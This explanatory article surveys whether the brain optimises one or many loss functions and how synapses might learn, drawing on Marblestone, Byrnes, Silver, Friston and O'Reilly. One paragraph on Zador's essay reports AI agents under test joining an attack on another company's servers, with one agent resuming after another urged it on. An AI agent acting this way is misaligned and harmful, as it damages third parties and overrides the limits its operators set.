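# Does the brain optimise several loss functions at once, and would that require learning rules other than backpropagation?

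## Loss functions, gradients and learning rules

An artificial neural network learns by changing the strengths of its connections to reduce its loss function, which measures with a single number how badly the network is doing at its task. For a network that sorts photographs, the loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct labels. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each connection should change to reduce the loss. A computer then makes the changes and repeats the cycle, often millions of times.

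Brains learn by changing connections too, and many neuroscientists now describe that learning in the same terms, though they disagree about how far the description holds. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain reduces many losses, which differ between regions and change as the brain develops. Others think that one objective is enough, or that the brain keeps several quantities good enough without optimising any of them. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism, because backpropagation uses information that a synapse may have no way of getting. In this literature "cost function" and "objective" mean the same as "loss function", except that an objective is sometimes a score to raise instead of a penalty to lower.

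### A network with two weights

A very small network can illustrate most of the vocabulary. An input x travels along a connection of strength u to a middle unit, whose activity is h = ux. A connection of strength v carries that activity to the output, y = vh. The two strengths are the network's weights, the parameters that learning can adjust. Suppose the input is 1, the correct output is 4, and the weights start at u = 2 and v = 3. The output is then 6, which is 2 too high. If the loss is the squared error, L = (y − 4)², it equals 4.

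The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss rises when that weight rises slightly and the other stays fixed. Backpropagation finds the slopes with the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the loss. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2(y − 4), which is 4. The output changes with v at a rate of h, which is 2, so the slope for v is 4 × 2 = 8. The output changes with the middle unit's activity at a rate of v, which is 3, so the loss changes with that activity at a rate of 4 × 3 = 12. The input is 1, so the slope for u is 12 × 1 = 12.

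For a small step of a given length, moving against the gradient reduces the loss most. Subtracting one hundredth of each slope changes u to 1.88 and v to 2.92, so the output falls to about 5.49 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.22. Subtracting one tenth of each slope is too large a step, because the output falls to 1.76 and the loss rises to 5.02. Training takes many small steps because the slopes describe the loss only near the current weights.

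The arithmetic is the same in a large network. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides it into a forward pass, which computes the activities and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and updates the weights. The backward pass gives each unit one number, like the earlier 4 for the output and 12 for the middle unit. It calculates each layer's numbers from those of the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the network.

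### Credit assignment and what a synapse can use

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each connection contributed to success or failure. Marblestone and colleagues describe a cruder solution than backpropagation, called "twiddling", in which the learner changes one weight slightly, runs the network again, and keeps the change if the loss falls. Testing every weight once in a network with a million weights takes a million trials.

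Nudging all the weights together takes only one trial, but the resulting change in the loss doesn't show how much each weight contributed. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, analysed a rule in which the brain changes all the synapses at random, keeps the change if performance improves and reverses it if performance worsens. The match between that change and the direction of steepest descent shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of synapses. If 1 is a perfect match, their formula gives about 0.08 for a hundred synapses and 0.0008 for a million, so almost all of the change is noise as far as the task is concerned.

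Backpropagation avoids this, but the correct change to one connection can depend on the strength of another. In the two-weight network, the slope for u is 2(y − 4) × v × x, so calculating the change to u requires the strength of v, a connection further down the line. A computer can look this up. In a brain, the connection is a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, stress that a synapse can change only by means of the chemical and electrical signals present at the synapse itself, a requirement they call locality. Exact backpropagation would need feedback pathways with the same connection strengths as the forward ones, and for this reason among others many neuroscientists think it implausible in the brain.

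Synaptic plasticity is lasting change in the strength of synapses caused by neural activity. The best-known rule for it goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the connection from one neuron to another strengthens when the first repeatedly helps to make the second fire. In the rule's simplest form, the change in the connection's strength, or weight, is proportional to the first neuron's activity multiplied by the second's.

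Both of those activities are available locally, but the Hebbian rule doesn't use the target. In the network above, the Hebbian change to v is proportional to 2 × 6 whatever the correct answer is, so it would push the output even further above 4. Certain forms of Hebbian plasticity do minimise a loss, even though the loss doesn't appear in the rule. They pick out the directions along which a neuron's inputs vary most, and Marblestone and colleagues point out that this minimises the error of reconstructing those inputs. Bredenberg and Savin give a contrary case, the Hopfield network, in which Hebbian changes store memories as stable patterns of activity. The learning is useful because it creates these patterns, not because the rule directly minimises an objective.

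### Many rules for one loss

A learning rule specifies how each connection changes, given the signals available to it. Gradient descent with backpropagation is one such rule. Bredenberg and Savin state that for any other rule to lower a loss by small steps, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by that weight's slope must be negative. Suppose that u, with a slope of 12, falls by 0.01 while v, with a slope of 8, rises by 0.01. The sum is −0.12 + 0.08, or −0.04, and the loss falls from 4 to 3.96, although v has moved in the wrong direction. A rule can therefore be partly wrong at many synapses and still improve performance.

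Quite different learning mechanisms remain possible. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that first settles into the activity that learning ought to produce, then changes its weights to consolidate that activity. Work on the older idea that the brain uses backpropagation also continues. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* presents a model of cortex in which something close to backpropagation runs continuously, with no separate learning phase. Nobody yet knows which mechanism, or which mixture, real brains use.

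The same condition makes it hard to infer which loss the brain is reducing, because a change that lowers one loss also lowers infinitely many similar ones. In the two-weight network, any step that brings the output closer to 4 reduces the squared error, the absolute error and the fourth power of the error, so the theorist chooses which of them to call the loss. Bredenberg and Savin write that one objective can "masquerade" as another, and they conclude that a plasticity rule is better thought of as serving a family of objectives.

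### What "several losses" can mean

The claim that the brain optimises several losses covers at least three different situations.

Different brain areas may each reduce a loss of their own. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that one area might reduce movement errors while another reduces surprise in visual input. Each synapse would then help reduce only one loss, although the brain as a whole would reduce several. Bredenberg and Savin like this idea because it could explain why synapses don't need information from distant circuits. They also see a drawback, since a change that helps one area's objective can easily harm another's, and they prefer a single objective where one is enough.

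Alternatively, the same synapses may serve several losses at once. This case is harder, because two losses can require opposite changes to one synapse, and it is also difficult to demonstrate. *How learning unfolds in the brain* (Hennig, Oby and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which monkeys moved a computer cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex. In one experiment, changes over a few hours appeared to reduce errors of direction, and changes over several weeks appeared to raise the rate of reward, in the same population of neurons. Hennig and colleagues treat these as two learning processes, but the two may not change the same synapses. On their account, the fast process may alter the inputs that reach the population, and only the slow one may rewire it.

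Finally, an animal as a whole has several needs, and different rewards, such as food and water, meet them. Raman and O'Leary describe work in which fruit flies learned to approach an odour after it was paired with either fructose, a sugar, or aspartic acid, an amino acid. The learned behaviour was the same for both, but it depended on different subsets of the neurons that deliver reward signals.

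The fly result is direct evidence about the number of teaching signals, which tell synapses in which direction to change, but only indirect evidence about the number of losses. Raman and O'Leary illustrate the difference with a tennis coach. A coach who marks each serve out of ten gives one number for the whole performance. A player who works out which parts of the serve earn good marks has a separate signal for each part, but there is still only one mark to raise. Similarly, backpropagation on the two-weight network produced two teaching signals from one loss, a 4 for the output and a 12 for the middle unit. A brain could also do the reverse, adding up several goals such as food, water and safety into one value and broadcasting it as a single teaching signal.

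### Two losses on one weight

Two losses that depend on the same synaptic weight w can conflict. For example, if one loss is (w − 1)² and the other is (w + 1)², the first is zero only at w = 1 and the second only at w = −1, so no value of w makes both zero.

Some values are still worse than others. At w = 3 both losses fall as w decreases, and at w = −3 both fall as w increases. Between −1 and 1 the slopes have opposite signs, so any move that lowers one loss raises the other. Every w from −1 to 1 is therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that no loss can go down without another going up. Biologists have begun to apply this idea to single neurons, whose ion channels must support useful computation without using too much energy. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* recommends using Pareto optimality to choose realistic models of these cells.

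Pareto-optimality does not select a point within the range. One way to select a point is scalarisation, which combines several losses into one, usually as a weighted sum. If the first loss has weight a, between 0 and 1, and the second has weight 1 − a, the slope of the sum is zero at w = 2a − 1. Equal weights give w = 0, where each loss is 1. With a = 3/4, w is 0.5 and the losses are 0.25 and 2.25.

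The weighted sum also simplifies to (w − (2a − 1))² + 4a(1 − a), a single squared error with target 2a − 1 plus a constant that learning cannot reduce. An observer who saw only how w changed could not tell this two-loss learner from one that minimised only that squared error.

Satisficing accepts any state in which every goal is good enough, instead of searching for a best point. If "good enough" means a loss of at most 2.25, both losses are acceptable when w lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A learner that stops as soon as both are acceptable ends at 0.5 if it starts at w = 3 and at −0.5 if it starts at −3, whereas gradient descent on the weighted sum, with suitably small steps, would reach the same point from both starts. If the limit is 1, only w = 0 qualifies, and no value of w meets a stricter limit. A satisficing state also need not be Pareto-optimal. If the limit is 9, for example, w = 1.5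 qualifies, even though moving to w = 1 would lower both losses.

How many losses a brain has and how it reduces them are separate questions, so evidence on one is not automatically evidence on the other. Backpropagation can handle any number of losses in one backward sweep once their weighting is fixed, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. A learner with only one loss can also reduce it without backpropagation, for example by the twiddling method. The two questions are more closely related when the weighting is not fixed in advance, because some algorithms then compare the separate gradients to find a compromise between them.

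### Objective, learning rule and architecture

In a 2019 paper, *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Blake Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists describe a learning system by its objective functions, learning rules and architecture. Architecture means which units connect to which, and how each unit turns its inputs into activity. The designer of an artificial network specifies all three, whereas training sets the weights.

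The one-weight example shows why architecture belongs on the list. The two losses conflict because they share a weight. If each loss has its own weight, and the losses and learning rule stay the same, one weight goes to 1, the other goes to −1, and both losses reach zero.

Real circuits also have architectural limits. In the cursor experiments that Hennig and colleagues review, experimenters changed the mapping from neural activity to cursor movement and tested how well monkeys adjusted. Within a day, the monkeys improved more on mappings that fitted the ways their neurons already tended to vary together. The task was always to reach the target, so the difference came from what the circuit could readily do. Hennig and colleagues therefore define learning as the optimisation of an objective by a learning rule, subject to constraints. They caution that the goal an experimenter sets is not necessarily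 the one that drives changes in the subject's brain.

Some papers count training data as a fourth component, including *Beyond the reducing valve*, which is about modelling altered states of consciousness. It also cites a large comparison in which models with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. A match between a model and recordings from visual cortex is therefore only weak evidence that the cortex shares the model's objective.

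## The case for many loss functions

Marblestone and colleagues (2016) still give the fullest argument for many losses. They hypothesise that the brain optimises cost functions, that these functions differ between areas and change over development, and that learning happens inside circuits whose layout already suits the problem. For example, areas with many internal loops may hold short-term memories, while the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, may direct information from one area to another.

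When Marblestone and colleagues say that the brain optimises cost functions, they mean more than that it minimises some quantity, as a soap film minimises its surface area. They hold that the brain can assign credit across many layers of neurons and has mechanisms for specifying which cost function each network gets, so that natural selection could fit those functions to the animal's needs. They cite experiments in which people kept the energy used in their movements low or balanced risk sensibly against gain. These results are weak evidence for the stronger claim, because evolution could produce efficient movements without any cost function that operates during an animal's lifetime.

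### Learning with few labels

The best argument for many loss functions starts from a shortage of labels. An engineer can train an image classifier on a million labelled photographs, but an infant gets few labels. Unlabelled experience is plentiful, and a brain can learn from it, for instance by predicting what it will see next or by predicting one half of a scene from the other.

Marblestone and colleagues expect brains to do a lot of general-purpose pattern finding in sensory input, but they doubt that it is enough, because it would not necessarily teach an animal the particular things it needs in the order it needs them. Some of those things have little effect on the statistics of sensory input. The direction of another person's gaze, for example, matters a great deal to a social animal but changes very little of the visual scene.

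They propose that evolution solved this with a sequence of cost functions, in which what an animal learns under one helps define the next. A duckling imprints on its parent by storing a template of the parent's appearance, then uses the template to set goals that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. Indigo buntings, which migrate at night, memorise the constellations before they leave the nest. Later they steer by that memory, and their hormones reverse the direction between the winter and summer flights.

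The proposal is more conjectural for humans. Babies are drawn from birth to patterns with the rough layout of an upright face, which a simple circuit could detect as two dots above a line. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that such a detector first trains a visual area to find faces. The area could then learn to tell expressions apart, using error signals from regions that process social reward.

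A crude detector can train a better one, as Marblestone and colleagues illustrate with a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues. The model learned to recognise hands without any labelled pictures. It began with a built-in detector for motion typical of hands, such as one thing setting another moving. It used the detector's output to learn what hands look like, and then where they sit in relation to the body. Because appearance and body position are different cues from motion, the model could recognise hands that the first detector missed, and each cue could help to improve the others. It could then learn to judge gaze direction from the rule of thumb that faces tend to point towards hands. The model shows that learning this way is possible, but when Marblestone and colleagues wrote, psychologists were still investigating whether infants do it.

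Another argument is that a genome can hold only limited information, and specifying a loss function from which a network can quickly learn a solution may take much less information than specifying the solution.

### Different teachers for different structures

An older argument for several kinds of learning comes from anatomy. In 1999 the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning and the cerebral cortex in unsupervised learning. The cerebellum is a densely folded structure at the back of the brain, and the basal ganglia are a group of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions.

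The three kinds of learning differ in their teaching signals. In supervised learning, every output gets its own error, so a learner who misses a cup finds out that the hand went too far left and stopped too low. Reinforcement learning gives only one score for the whole attempt, like the tennis coach's mark out of ten, and Marblestone and colleagues consider it generally much less efficient than supervised learning. Unsupervised learning has no outside teacher, and its objective is defined on the inputs themselves.

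In Doya's scheme, the kind of learning differs between large brain structures but is the same throughout the cortex. Marblestone and colleagues go further and suppose that different cortical areas optimise different things.

### How a genome could reward a concept it has never met

A pattern as simple as two dots above a line is easy to specify in a genome, but people also care about things that could not be specified there. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, and each person has to learn the concept of a colleague. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed an explanation, which Marblestone described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

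In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of circuits that the genome specifies. It runs innate reactions and sends rewards and other teaching signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes uses this division to explain how squirrels and people can learn such different things with broadly similar cortical learning algorithms. In his simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human brainstem rewards high social status.

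The steering subsystem has its own sensory detectors. Mice, for example, apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects the expanding dark shape of a diving bird and makes them run. The genome can wire this detector to this response because it specifies both, but it cannot wire a learned concept such as "colleague" to a response in the same way, because which neurons represent the concept depends on the individual's experience.

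Marblestone uses a spider to illustrate how the brain gets round this. When something small, dark and fast moves towards a person, the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure with innate visual processing, detects it, the person flinches, and a particular group of neurons in the hypothalamus fires. Meanwhile, a circuit in the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict this firing slightly in advance. The circuit receives input from the person's whole learned picture of the world, including neurons that respond to the word "spider". If those neurons help the prediction, their connections to the circuit strengthen. Later, when someone says "there's a spider on your back", the circuit predicts a flinch even though the person has seen nothing, and its output can set off the innate reaction. The genome only has to specify the flinch signal and a circuit that learns to predict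 it.

Such a predictor can pick out the right concept. Suppose it receives one input for "spider" and one for "kitchen", each either 0 or 1, and its prediction is the sum of the active inputs' weights. Both weights start at zero. After each event, the weight of every active input changes by half of the prediction error, which is the flinch signal minus the prediction. A spider in the kitchen causes a flinch, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. The person then enters the kitchen when there is no spider and doesn't flinch, so the "kitchen" weight falls to 0.25. After another round of both events the weights are about 0.63 and 0.19, and with further repetition they approach 1 and 0. This rule is gradient descent on the squared prediction error. It needs no backward sweep through layers, because the error is available at the predictor itself.

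In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, Byrnes describes largely the same mechanism as Marblestone. His main example is a golfer who learns to flinch at a shout of "Fore!" because a blow to the face often follows. He stresses that such a circuit learns faster than a reinforcement learner because its teaching signal specifies what the output should have been. The location of the predictors is less settled. Marblestone mentioned the amygdala and cortex to Patel, but in his essay for the magazine Asterisk, *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he reports that Byrnes expects to find them mainly in the "extended striatum", a group of structures centred on the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia.

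The short-term circuit can trigger a flinch a fraction of a second early, but many human motives concern the more distant future. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes adds a loop around this circuit so that it can predict, for instance, a meal in the next ten minutes. According to Marblestone's essay, Byrnes envisages perhaps hundreds to thousands of predictors, each with its own target, such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing. One of them estimates a thought's overall valence, roughly how rewarding it is. Each predictor reduces its own error, so the scheme contains very many losses, but they largely act on separate connections and need not push the same synapse in opposite directions.

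Byrnes also thinks the cerebellum has about 300,000 short-term predictors, though the number is only a best guess. He thinks they send signals early to make up for delays in the nervous system. This fits Doya's view that the cerebellum does supervised learning.

One reader of Byrnes's post on the short-term predictor questioned the sharp distinction between hardwired and learned circuits. Newborn opossums climb to their mother's pouch and attach to a teat, which seemed to the reader too complex for the hypothalamus and brainstem to produce alone. Byrnes replied that infant rats without a cortex still appear to suckle normally, but conceded that this is not definitive. The reader also suggested that the genome might give a learning circuit a useful starting point. Byrnes doubts this, but thinks the rest of the theory would hold even if it were true.

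Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". His essay cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. But those regions also control hormones, body temperature and reflexes, which need specialised cells whether or not the regions teach the cortex anything. More direct support comes from fruit flies, in which about twenty types of dopamine neuron signal to different compartments of a learning centre. The theory is least worked out for the social emotions. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes offers examples of the kind of algorithm to look for but does not present them as complete or accurate.

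### A few wants and a large mind

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador applies a similar idea to AI safety in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), arguing that in biological brains a small set of wants keeps "durable control over a much larger cognitive system". The essay begins with an incident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another urged it on. By Zador's definitions, the agents knew the attack was harmful, because that fact was represented somewhere inside them, but did not care, because the fact did not change what they did.

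Zador's small set of wants is compatible with Byrnes's hundreds or thousands of predictors, because an animal with a few drives could still need many predictors to recognise the situations relevant to them. Hunger alone might require separate predictions about tastes, smells and places, each with its own error.

### One optimiser, many goals

None of this requires a different learning rule for each loss. Marblestone and colleagues think that Hebbian self-organisation alone cannot account for the brain's learning ability, and they expect many circuits to use some efficient approximation to gradient descent. One candidate, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections, so the feedback connections don't need to match the forward ones. The forward weights adapt until those errors become useful. In the simulations they cite, this works nearly as well as backpropagation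 on a variety of tasks. Marblestone and colleagues think the brain may also use other mechanisms, such as those that let people remember something after a single exposure. Marblestone remains undecided about the cortex, telling Patel that it may run "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers, but that some researchers suspect a different algorithm.

Marblestone and colleagues suggest that evolution separated the optimiser from the goals. Engineers who apply deep learning to a new problem usually keep backpropagation and design a new loss. If the cortex has a similar division, a mutation that improves its general learning algorithm would benefit every area, while a change to one area's cost function could improve that area's work without altering the algorithm. The six-layered cortex might be the common optimiser, with each area receiving its cost function as an extra input. Alternatively,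 wiring features shared by all areas could specify the optimiser, and features that vary between areas could specify the goals. It is not known whether either arrangement exists. Byrnes (2026) takes a similar view of the learning algorithm in *My AGI safety research*, attributing the "secret sauce" of human intelligence to one big, "uniform-ish" learning algorithm centred on the cortex.

The brain could optimise many loss functions while the animal as a whole pursues reward. Marblestone and colleagues treat a global reward signal as important but only part of the explanation, and they allow for slow optimisation across the entire brain alongside faster optimisation within an area or a single neuron.

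### How to test it

Marblestone and colleagues propose several experiments. The simplest is to examine a circuit after learning. If it minimises a known cost function, its neurons should end up close to the optimum that a simulation finds. Another is to disturb a trained circuit, for example by changing connections through a brain–machine interface, and check whether learning brings it back to the predicted state. If researchers could identify the connections that carry error signals, they could also stimulate them to impose a cost function of their own and see whether the circuit learns to minimise it.

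A more mathematical test would track how synapses influence one another's changes. Under gradient descent, these influences are symmetric. In the two-weight network with u = 2 and v = 3, raising v increases the slope for u at a rate of 16, and raising u increases the slope for v at the same rate. The simple Hebbian rule fails this test. It changes u in proportion to u alone, so v has no effect, but it changes v in proportion to u²v, which rises with u at a rate of 12. The rule therefore can't be gradient descent on any loss. In a large network, such asymmetries show up as a rotating component in the pattern of weight changes, and Marblestone and colleagues predict that this component should be weak wherever synapses approximate gradient descent. When they wrote, nobody could monitor enough synapses to test this.

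Even a clear result would leave the number of losses open, since a sum of several losses would pass the test as well as a single loss. Counting losses requires comparing brain areas. Marblestone and colleagues suggest inferring each area's cost function from how its synapses change, and searching for distinct types of cell or synapse that correspond to distinct cost functions. They also recommend disturbing a circuit locally and measuring how far the resulting learning spreads, which would indicate how many neurons share an error signal. These comparisons are hard to interpret because two areas with the same cost function and learning rule will still develop differently if they receive different inputs.

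## The case for a single objective

Several theories hold that the brain has a single objective, but they make quite different claims. One is about the goal that an animal's behaviour serves, and another proposes a quantity that perception and action both reduce. A third describes how synapses change throughout the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain found only in mammals. A fourth is about the scale on which an animal compares its options.

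### One reward for every ability

A reinforcement learner tries to maximise its total reward, a score it can receive at every moment. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence can all arise from maximising this reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves, but it doesn't need a separate objective for each ability. Silver and colleagues add that a single goal explains why an ability exists. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because otherwise a crocodile may eat it.

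Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately, with a different objective for each, and had found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all of them together. Go is much simpler than a squirrel's environment, though, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need in a richer one. This matters because the case for many losses starts from the fact that animals get little instructive feedback.

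The hypothesis does not specify how an agent works internally. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to pursue reward indirectly, through subgoals such as predicting future reward or building a model of the world. Their view is therefore compatible with Marblestone and colleagues' picture of an animal that pursues reward while its brain optimises many losses.

### What one number leaves out

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward cannot express every sensible compromise between goals. Their main mathematical point is that a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal options. Suppose an animal can feed in a field that offers 10 units of food and no safety, in a burrow that offers no food and 10 units of safety, or under a hedge that offers 4 of each. If food has weight a and safety 1 − a, the field scores 10a, the burrow 10(1 − a)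 and the hedge 4. The hedge beats the field only if a is below 0.4, and beats the burrow only if a is above 0.6, so no weighting selects it, although an animal that needs some of both should choose it.

This rules out weighted sums but not every way of combining the two amounts into a single number. If the score is the smaller of the two amounts, the hedge scores 4 and the other two options score 0. But if the score is calculated at each moment, an animal that eats in the morning and drinks in the evening would score zero all day, even though it met both needs. The reward therefore has to depend on how hungry and thirsty the animal already is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a reward that depends on the animal's state can handle shifting priorities, so having many drives does not by itself refute the single-reward view.

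The harder cases are goals that no single number can express. Vamplew and colleagues cite lexicographic preferences, as in an animal that always takes the safer option and considers food only when options are equally safe. If safety varies continuously, no single score reproduces those choices. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a scalar reward excludes incomparable goals, where neither outcome is better but they aren't equally good, and incommensurable ones, where no amount of one good makes up for the lack of another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) aims to specify every condition that goals must satisfy before a single reward can represent them.

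Another goal that is hard to capture with a single reward is to do something a fixed share of the time, such as foraging on half of all occasions. If foraging earns r and hiding earns s, foraging with probability p earns pr + (1 − p)s on average. This is a straight line in p, so the best value is 0 or 1, unless r = s, when every value is equally good. No choice of r and s makes one half the single best value. However, an animal that remembered its last choice could be rewarded for alternating. An animal that always put safety before food would starve, and it is unclear how many real animals have goals that can't be captured by a single reward.

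Vamplew and colleagues make a more practical argument about learning. Suppose a hungry animal finds food in one place and water in another. If it stores only how rewarding each place was at the time, it gives the water a value near zero and has to learn again when it becomes thirsty. If it stores food and water separately, it can revalue both places as soon as it becomes thirsty. This is a good reason to keep several predictions, whether or not the animal adds them up when it acts.

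Vamplew and colleagues also point to the number of biological signals behind even a simple need. Taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of salt concentration in the blood all affect how much an animal values salt. Natural selection may favour a single outcome, reproduction, but the animal has hunger, thirst and social attachment, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. They conclude that these objectives cannot share one reward signal, partly because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. That goes too far, because a weighted sum could put pain first if its weights changed with the state of the body. The biology shows that many signals contribute to reward, but the brain may still combine them.

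### One bound on surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle proposes a different single objective, which is to minimise free energy. Free energy is an easier-to-compute substitute for surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model of the world assigns to an observation. Computing surprise exactly is usually impractical because it requires summing over every possible cause of the observation. Free energy equals surprise plus a penalty for the mismatch between what the brain currently believes about the cause and what it ought to believe given the evidence. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise.

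Suppose an animal is outside on one night in ten, and someone lying awake hears a rustle. The chance of a rustle is 0.8 with an animal there and 0.2 without one, so the overall probability of a rustle is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. By Bayes' rule, the listener should now put the chance of an animal at 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. A listener who puts it at 0.5 has a free energy of 1.43, and correcting the belief to 0.31 lowers this to 1.35.

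Perception can't reduce free energy below that, but action can, by changing what the listener hears. Silence had a probability of 0.74, so its surprise is only 0.30, and shutting the window reduces the free energy further. Goals can be treated as expectations in the same way. If the model gives high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, a fever is surprising, and acting to reduce surprise means cooling down. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* credits Friston with using one quantity to unify keeping the body stable, perceiving the world and choosing actions, which researchers had treated as separate problems.

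The usual objection is that a quantity this general rules out very little. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) partly accept this in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball. They say a theory becomes falsifiable when it specifies a particular generative model, a description of how hidden causes produce observations.

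Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, showed that if the brain can represent any belief, minimising free energy is the same as exact Bayesian inference, so the two theories make identical predictions. Predictive coding, in which some neurons signal the difference between predicted and actual input, follows only with four further assumptions: a hierarchical model, beliefs that take a simple bell-shaped form, an approximation to the free energy, and gradient descent. Experiments that favour predictive coding therefore support the free energy principle and these assumptions together, and it is hard to say how much they support the principle itself.

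The free energy account treats goals just as flexibly. If finding food is worth 2 and finding nothing is worth 0, a theorist can assign them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, whose logarithms also differ by 2. Minimising surprise then favours food exactly as much as maximising value does. The same conversion works for any list of values, and Gershman describes this form of the account as potentially Bayesian decision theory "in disguise". It makes distinctive predictions only when what the animal expects differs from what it wants.

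Mangalam (2025) makes a harsher criticism in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, arguing that theorists often choose the prior beliefs in such models after seeing the data, and use "prediction error" so loosely that it can describe nearly any neural response. His criticism is aimed more at modelling practice than at the mathematics, and would not apply to a model whose priors were fixed in advance. Silver and colleagues instead reject surprise minimisation because it does not direct an agent towards a wide variety of goals. Gershman's conversion weakens that objection by letting a theorist build any goal into the expectations, but the principle then loses much of what made it different from reward.

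### One learning principle for the neocortex

O'Reilly (2026) makes a more testable proposal about how synapses change. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* argues that an adequate theory needs a powerful learning algorithm, known brain circuits that could run it, and a chemical mechanism at the synapse. O'Reilly considers backpropagation the only algorithm that has proved powerful enough, and he thinks only the temporal derivative model explains how the neocortex could approximate it. His confidence in backpropagation comes from its success in AI, but that success doesn't show that evolution had no alternative.

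In the model, the cortex predicts what will happen next and then receives the outcome. The same neurons represent both, one after the other, and the error is the change in their activity. Connections in the cortex run in both directions, so when the outcome changes the activity of one group of neurons, the change also reaches the neurons that helped produce the prediction. Under certain conditions, the change at each neuron approximates the error signal that backpropagation would compute for it. Unlike predictive coding, this scheme needs no separate neurons to signal errors.

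Each synapse changes in proportion to the product of the sending and receiving neurons' activities during the outcome, minus the same product during the prediction phase. In the earlier network with two weights, the middle unit's activity was 2, the output was 6 and the target was 4. If the middle unit stays at 2, the change to v is proportional to 2 × 4 − 2 × 6 = −4. The weight falls, as it should, whereas the simple Hebbian rule would have raised it. The value −4 is also half the gradient of 8, with the sign reversed. In the full model, the lower outcome would also reduce the middle unit's activity, which would make the earlier weight u fall.

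O'Reilly thinks the pulvinar, a large nucleus of the thalamus, produces the alternation between phases. Many fairly weak connections from higher cortical areas build up a prediction in the pulvinar. It also receives a few very strong connections from lower areas, whose neurons fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and each burst briefly imposes the actual outcome. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex without subtracting one from the other. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. The mediodorsal nucleus, another part of the thalamus, plays the same role for the frontal cortex.

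A synapse still has to compare two moments in time. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes do this: CaMKII, which promotes strengthening, and DAPK1, which promotes weakening. Both respond to calcium entering the receiving neuron, but CaMKII would have to respond faster. If the calcium signal rises from 1 to 2, CaMKII might reach 1.9 while DAPK1 is still at 1.4, and the synapse strengthens. If the signal falls, DAPK1 stays higher and the synapse weakens. If the signal is steady, the two balance.

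In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026), Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the predicted pattern in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second (Hz) for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100, and injected a matching low or high current into the receiving neuron. After ten repetitions, they measured the strength of the connection for up to 45 minutes.

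| Rate in first half, then second half | Strength after 30–35 minutes (1 = unchanged) | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 Hz throughout | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 Hz throughout | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

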